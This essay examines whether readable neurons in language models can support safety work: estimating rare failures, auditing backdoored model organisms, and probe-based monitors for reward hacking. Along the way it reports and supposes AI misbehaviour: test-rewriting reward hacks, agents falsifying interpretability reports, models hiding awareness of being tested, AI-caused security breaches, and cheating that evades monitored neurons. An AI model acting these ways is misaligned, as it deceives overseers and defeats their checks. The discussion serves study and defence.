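*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), which Hilton co-wrote, sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Sampling estimates a quantity by running the network on many random inputs and counting the results. A researcher could instead estimate that quantity from the network's structure. If the researcher really understands the network, this estimate should be at least as accurate as one from sampling with the same amount of computation.

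The bar detector makes the difference easy to see. Suppose each of its four pixels has a 1 percent chance of being dark, independently of the others. A vertical bar needs both pixels on one side to be dark and both on the other side to be light, so its probability is

2 × 0.01² × 0.99² ≈ 0.000196

or about 1 in 5,100. Someone who didn't understand the network would have to run it on about 5,100 random pictures, on average, to see a single bar. To measure the rate to within about 10 percent, they would need around half a million. Someone who does understand it can get the exact answer in one line.

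Labels alone don't allow this in a larger network. Suppose two neurons are each active on 1 percent of texts, and a third is active only when both of them are. A researcher could label all three correctly and still not know how often the third is active. If the first two are always active together, the third is active on 1 percent of texts. If they are independent, it is active on 1 in 10,000, and if they are never active together, it is never active. The researcher also has to know how the first two depend on each other in the texts the model will receive. Qwen3-32B has about 5 trillion pairs of poles, and larger groups can matter too.

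ARC is a long way from doing this for a large model. In November 2025, Neyman and colleagues reported progress on MLPs with random weights and on trained MLPs with two layers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) says ARC eventually hopes to track structure as training adds it to a model, then use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody had ever seen it fail. If Hilton had this standard in mind, even 0.01 percent might be too high.

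Hilton's figure has the same weakness as Cammarata's, because it depends on what one counts. Bushnaq's idea of converting errors into lost training compute could give it a definite meaning. Researchers would rebuild a model entirely from their explanations and ask how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performs equally well. If the answer were a ten-thousandth of the original compute, they could say that they understood 0.01 percent of the model. That result is plausible, given how much compute Bushnaq thought a model could lose from a single SAE. But there is no sign that Hilton calculated his figure this way, and he may simply have meant "almost nothing".

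Hilton and Cammarata could both be right about the same model, because a researcher could know what 90 percent of its poles respond to and still be unable to estimate how often it will do something rare. Hilton's worry about the public seems justified, since headline writers can easily turn "we can read most of the parts" into "we understand the machine." Cammarata partly agreed when he told his interviewer that he had not found a full solution.

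### Text that nobody sampled

Four days after the follow-up paper, testingthewaters raised a different problem by asking which texts Goodfire's results came from. testingthewaters argued that researchers first wanted to interpret models because they hoped to explain, and even anticipate, the unexpected harmful things models sometimes do in situations unlike their training data. An explanation that works only on text like the training data would be least reliable in those situations, where researchers most need it.

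The four-pixel corner detector can illustrate this. If a researcher tested it only on single bars, the description "left or top bar" would predict its behaviour perfectly. Testing a million more single bars would make the researcher more confident in the description without improving it, and it would still wrongly predict how the detector responds to a corner.

A larger sample of language has the same limitation. If a description makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen web passages, a researcher can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such passages. But if the sample contained no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the researcher can't infer from this result how often the description fails on them.

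Another proposed test uses constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave. Developers may emphasize these in the later stages of training, so they could influence a model far more than their share of ordinary text would suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to any formal rules on web pages might have a special role when the rules are the model's own. Someone describing the neuron from web pages would call it a neuron for regulations and miss this role, which is what a developer most wants to know about.

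It's also unclear whether Goodfire's results on the model it chose apply to leading companies' best models, because those companies don't publish the architectures. testingthewaters still thinks it reasonable to expect that at least some of the results do, perhaps until developers switch to fully recurrent designs, in which a network carries a hidden state forward from step to step.

Goodfire went beyond ordinary text by having AI models write passages to test its descriptions, but the models based those passages on the descriptions themselves. If the description is "Colorado", the model will write about Colorado, or perhaps Utah, and won't discover that the neuron is also active on a certain kind of jailbreak.

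A search in the opposite direction would be a better test. A program would look for text that strongly activates a neuron, and a judge who had read only the neuron's description would reject any text the description already covered. With the corner detector, this search would reject the left column and the top row and find the corner. With a language model, it could show which descriptions fail, and on what kind of input, before a user encounters the failure.

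Cammarata has particular reason to take this objection seriously, because he now blames his own 2019 mistake on tools that showed him too many dogs and not enough other things.

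## Would readable neurons make AI systems safer?

Cammarata is optimistic about safety largely because readable neurons would speed up research. If a network's own neurons make sense, researchers can start experimenting on it without training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first. Cammarata calls this "rapid normal science". AI agents could do most of this research, perhaps soon enough to help align the systems that companies are building now.

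Cammarata wants agents to do this work because large models have too many poles for people to examine. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 270 working years, while 10,000 agents at the same pace would finish in a little over two days. But agents could label SAE features just as quickly, so the speed comes mostly from using agents. Clean neurons would mainly improve accuracy, because the agents would experiment on the network itself and wouldn't inherit an SAE's mistakes.

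The plan also depends on agents that report their results honestly. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have recently tried to cover up disallowed actions. Suppose an agent gave false descriptions of 1 percent of Qwen3-32B's poles. People who rechecked 300 poles at random would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false description. If the agent lied only about the 50 poles that mattered most, the chance would be about 0.5 percent. People would therefore have to recheck every neuron that a safety decision relies on, and they might still miss the ones an agent had steered them away from.

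### From a description to a decision

Going from a description of a neuron to a decision about safety takes several steps. If a coding model sometimes rewrites a failing test to make it pass instead of fixing the program, researchers might find a neuron described as "about to change a test". They would first have to check that the description holds in the model's long, messy coding transcripts, since it may be based only on ordinary text.

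Then they need to know whether the neuron contributes to the cheating or only accompanies it. They could switch it off and repeat the same tasks. If the model cheated on 8 percent of tasks before and 1 percent afterwards, the neuron is part of the cause. If the rate stays at 8 percent, the neuron may only accompany the cheating, or other neurons may be producing the same effect.

The neuron should also be active when a user asks the model to update an outdated test. This update differs from cheating only because the user gave permission, perhaps thousands of words earlier, so the researchers also have to trace the attention that carries this information forward.

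What the researchers need to know depends on what they want to do. To pause the model and ask a person to look, they only need a neuron that reliably activates when the model cheats. To repair the model, they need to know what causes the cheating. To release it, they need evidence that it rarely cheats by any route, including those that don't involve this neuron.

Repair can also backfire if developers penalize the model during training whenever the neuron is active, because training would then favour any way of cheating that leaves the neuron inactive. Ten neurons with similar output vectors and activations of 0.5, too weak for most tools to pick out, could replace one neuron with an activation of 5. The model would still cheat, but the original neuron would no longer alert the developers.

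### Detecting harm without examples

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested how useful neurons are for safety work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. To find neurons for a particular purpose, they used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They relied on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description, and what the J-lens shows about its effect on the model's output. This method needs no labelled examples and, unlike classifiers and SAEs, no training.

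The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, which looks for text close in meaning to a query. This result is useful because those searches, like the neurons, don't require labelled examples. A keyword search for "explosive" would flag a mining report and miss a request that used a euphemism. A neuron can do better because its activation already reflects much of the text's meaning.

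Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons, as expected, because they can combine many activations and adjust the weight of each to fit the examples. The neurons could still be useful against a new kind of misuse, which may come with hardly any examples to train on. Their value depends on how many examples a classifier needs to outperform the best neuron. If it needs a thousand, the neuron could provide some protection during the first weeks of a new threat, but if ten are enough, the neuron has little practical value.

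Shone and Dunlap also used neurons for steering, by adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream while the model generated text. This changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. SAE features did worse than even difference-in-means in *AxBench*, so neurons seem to have done well by comparison, though the tasks may not have been equally hard. But prompting beat both SAE features and difference-in-means there, and a developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour will usually try prompting first.

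For safety, steering may be more useful as a way to test a neuron's description. If a neuron supposedly promotes flattery, adding its vector should make the model flatter people. But a neuron normally adds its vector only when the context activates it, while steering adds it everywhere. A successful test therefore shows what the neuron can make the model do, but researchers still have to find out when it does so in ordinary use.

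### Reading a hidden behaviour from the weights

The auditing result is probably the best evidence for Cammarata's hope. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original and found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. An auditor can therefore look at which neurons changed and use what researchers already know about them, instead of describing the whole network again.

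They tried this on model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. The rest involved subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap built methods that find them from the weights.

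Backdoors show why it matters that the evidence is in the weights. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000. A developer who tried a million sequences per second would need nearly 200,000 years to test all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. But finetuning has to change some weights to make the model respond to the trigger, and an auditor could notice that change without typing the trigger. Subliminal learning is a good test for a similar reason, since someone who read the training data would see nothing wrong with it.

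These audits could compare the model with a clean original, which real audits may lack. Developers save checkpoints, but a long training run changes many neurons for legitimate reasons. To use invented numbers, 20 neurons belonging to a hidden behaviour would be one in ten of the 200 noticeably changed by a small finetune, but one in 10,000 of the 200,000 changed by a major run. An auditor who knows that a model has a planted flaw will also keep looking until something turns up, so a fair trial should include models with no flaw to measure false alarms.

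Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide a model's hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has hoped that looking inside models would let developers find out what dangerous knowledge the models have. He also hoped it might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which they can currently discover only by trial and error.

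### Monitors that don't need clean neurons

Goodfire's safety work doesn't always start from neurons. In September 2026, a month before the essay, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* described a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The researchers, who included three of the follow-up paper's five authors, built probes to detect this signal in real time and at scale. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It can work even if no individual neuron is readable, as long as some combination of activations separates cheating from honest work.

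Clean neurons could still help developers decide whether to trust a probe. A simple probe's score measures how far the residual stream points along one direction. Each neuron contributes its activation multiplied by the overlap between its output vector and that direction, so a neuron with an activation of 5 and an overlap of 0.4 adds 2 to the score. If the largest contributions to a probe for cheating come from neurons related to concealing errors, the probe has probably learned what its makers intended. If they come from neurons related to Python test files, it has learned the subject of its training examples and may miss an agent that cheats while using a web browser.

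Anthropic has moved further away from Cammarata's method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to translate its activations into text and back. The first copy describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

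They used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Safety teams can use this finding, which concerns a leading closed model. But the tool relies on the kind of second model that Cammarata wants researchers to do without.

His worry about second models applies here. Nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being true, so training could still produce a misleading sentence if it helped with the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Neurons could provide another check. If Claude is described as suspecting a test, neurons for tests and evaluations should be active, and switching them off should change Claude's behaviour.

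### Goodfire inside OpenAI

The Information reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The breaches prompted OpenAI's interest in Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, but Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

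Under an arrangement OpenAI announced on 16 November, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

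Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also points out that the programme falls short of the "employee-level access" that Altman had promised outside evaluators in September. The first criticism seems fair, because a company that helps OpenAI debug its models is badly placed to judge whether they are safe. But this kind of work may be a more informative test of Cammarata's ideas than an independent verdict would be. OpenAI says that assessors can receive model checkpoints and training data where an evaluation needs them. With those, Goodfire could watch neurons develop in a leading model and check whether changes in them give early warning of changes in behaviour.

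Whether it will do so is unclear, since OpenAI's description mentions model internals but not neurons. The public may also learn little about the most capable models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by another assessor, Transluce, says that OpenAI can request redactions and that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. If Goodfire accepted similar terms, it could not publish its findings on whether neurons in those models are readable.

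### Anthropic shortens its horizon

On 3 December, seven weeks after the essay, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change of priorities. Its main goal had been to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how they interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying model cognition at levels more abstract than individual parts.

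One reason is that Anthropic now has real misbehaviour to investigate, including cyberattacks by its models on people and systems. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation influenced it. Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to that "thinking". Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

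The team therefore sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. These can help catch problems that its outputs and written reasoning don't reveal, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Most of this change came before the essay appeared, so it is hard to read as a rejection of it. The team's difficulties also came largely from work with SAEs and similar tools, so Cammarata could argue that the team had tried to explain networks in terms of the wrong parts. Some of its new work resembles his proposal. Lindsey reports early progress in using AI agents to locate components of a model involved in alignment problems, and Shone and Dunlap did their neuron research as part of an Anthropic programme.

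Still, the team responded to its difficulties by working on methods that can be useful without a complete list of parts, rather than by returning to neurons. Google DeepMind's team had done the same a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata and Lindsey both want interpretability to help with the systems companies are building now, but they disagree about whether explaining the network's parts is a quick enough way to do that. Anthropic's choice is weak evidence about the networks themselves, because a team could believe that nearly every neuron is readable and still decide that monitors are more urgent.

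### Why a clean audit proves less than a bad one

Researchers can show that a model has a harmful mechanism by finding one and switching it off to confirm its effect. Showing that a model has none is harder, because they would have to rule out every mechanism that could cause harm, including those that no test has activated.

Readable neurons would help with this, up to a point. Suppose a harmful behaviour depends on 20 poles, and researchers don't understand 3 percent of all poles. If that 3 percent were scattered at random, the chance that it included all 20 would be practically zero, so researchers could nearly always read part of the mechanism. But they might not recognize it. Poles for passwords, sending email and the user's absence are each harmless and necessary for ordinary work. The harm comes from how they combine, so Nanda's objection about whole networks matters most here. The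 poles nobody understands may also not be scattered at random, since rare behaviours probably depend more on neurons that are rarely active and therefore hard to study.

This problem remains even if Shone and Dunlap are right that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, because a neuron with a single clear function can still contribute to something harmful.

The more likely an audit is to catch a real problem, the more reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden harmful behaviour. If the audit catches 80 percent of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If it catches only 20 percent, the chance falls to about 8 percent. Developers can measure the catch rate only on behaviours they already know about, most of which researchers have planted. A flaw that developed gradually over months of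 training, alongside everything else the model learned, could be much harder to find than one that somebody added quickly.

Nearly all the published evidence about neurons in language models also comes from open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The models that worry safety researchers most are stronger and closed, and their training may have shaped their neurons differently. Their developers could run Tigges and colleagues' tests and publish the scores without revealing the model's architecture, much as Anthropic published findings from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 without releasing the model.
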